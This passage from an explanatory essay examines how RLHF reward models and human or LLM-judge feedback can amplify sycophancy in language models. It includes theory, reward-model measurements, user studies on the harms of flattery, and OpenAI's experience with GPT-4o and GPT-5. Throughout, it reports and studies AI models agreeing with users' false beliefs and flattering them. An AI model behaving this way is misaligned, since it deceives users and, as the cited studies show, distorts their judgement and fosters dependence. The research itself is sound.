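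Under heavy training, the highest rewards matter more than the averages. If the explained correction had a reward of 2.5, agreeing answers would still have the higher average reward, at 1.5 compared with 1.25. Light training with $\beta = 10$ would raise the share of agreeing answers slightly, to 50.5%, but training with $\beta = 1$ would lower it to 43%. A flattering answer with an unusually high reward can have the opposite effect. The starting model's knowledge also matters. If the model agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, light training hardly changes its behaviour, because $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01.

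The difference in reward comes from the raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits those preferences, the difference equals the average log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log odds are −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a slightly higher average reward.

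### Measurements and a proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons score agreement with the user above correction. They used questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30 to 40% of the prompts.

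They then generated several answers to each prompt with an SFT model and used the reward model to select the best. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. A public model trained with PPO from the same SFT model was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model.

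The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The researchers told the model to support the user for one set of answers and to be accurate for the other, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect a more encouraging style. At least one prompt contains no false belief, because the user only suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue. On most prompts the correction scored higher, so optimising the reward should reduce sycophancy there.

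Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the penalty is exactly 1. It lowers the rewards of the two agreeing answers to 1 and 0, the same as those of the corrections, and their combined share stays at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, this correction produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF.

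They haven't trained a model with this penalty. It requires a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief, including agreement by hint or omission, and a model in training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so it doesn't reduce any already present in the starting model.

### How often people prefer agreeable answers

Raters' preference for agreement was already visible in 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still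 scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects a preference for fuller answers.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so they had no pride at stake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they have not tested this.

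Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise texts the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the poem mistakes became less common. This is consistent with the covariance result, because a reward's effect depends on which answers the starting model gives. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

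*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on how flattery in advice affects the person who receives it. Two of the experiments had already appeared in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't.

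| Effect of the sycophantic model | Real conflict, live chat | Imagined disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +25% | +43% and +62% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% | −21% and −28% |

Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that a person had written the reply did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. In messages to the other party, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

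These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery led people to worse judgements, at least by the Reddit users' standards.

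In the 2026 study *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of the participants, 54.6% picked the sycophantic model, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to report that their choice gave the most useful advice.

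### Immediate and considered approval

People may judge an answer differently once they have seen its consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was lower where there were signs, often including regret, that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted. This resembles the shopping experiment, in which customers liked a misleading assistant until they learnt what they had bought, although this study was only observational.

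However, people don't always reject flattery after thinking about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some people who valued ChatGPT's validation as emotional support and others who stopped trusting any of its feedback after noticing the flattery.

OpenAI faced the same division when it made ChatGPT less flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but measuring it by how often people return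 wouldn't have exposed the problem with the April update, because people returned to that version more often too.

### Whether the feedback or the method is at fault

Defenders of RLHF can reply that the method only optimises the reward it is given, so the fault lies in the feedback. The theory partly supports them, since optimisation can't create a preference for agreement, although it can amplify one. OpenAI's account is also consistent with their argument, since the company had used reinforcement learning all along and blamed a change in the mix of rewards.

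In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked how strongly human feedback in three public datasets favours agreement. An LLM judge rated how far each answer validated the user's claims.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers in the role of users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
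| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable answers is weak, and often strongest when the user's claim is valid and agreement is appropriate. It also depends on who gives the feedback and how. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preferred answer was more agreeable by a net 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

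But a weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on the model. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, or odds of 1.43 to 1. If two answers differed only in agreement, perfect training with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by 1.43 to the tenth power, or about 35. A model that agreed 10% of the time before training would then agree 79% of the time. This is an extreme case, because real answers differ in many other ways and actual training is far from perfect. Still, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these datasets, so they can't rule out substantial amplification.

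Replacing people with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote grading rules for each value from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.2 3B on rules that emphasised each value and on rules that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap is small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. With 20 values chosen at random, the direction varied.

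The fault therefore lies in the reward, not in human feedback alone. Flawed feedback would still be a fault of RLHF as developers practise it, because the method includes choosing whom to ask, what to ask them and how much weight to give their answers. The objective also has no term for truth, so training maximises any preference for agreement that enters the reward.

The same study measured sycophancy in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, using 3,298 messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The automatic grader matched human labels about 92% of the time, so the lowest rates are uncertain, but the spread is far too wide to be grading error. Evidently, a model can go through modern post-training without becoming prone to this kind of agreement, although the comparison can't show which part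 of the training made the difference.

When the researchers put a short profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. A test on isolated prompts can therefore understate how sycophantic a model is with people it has information about, even without further training.
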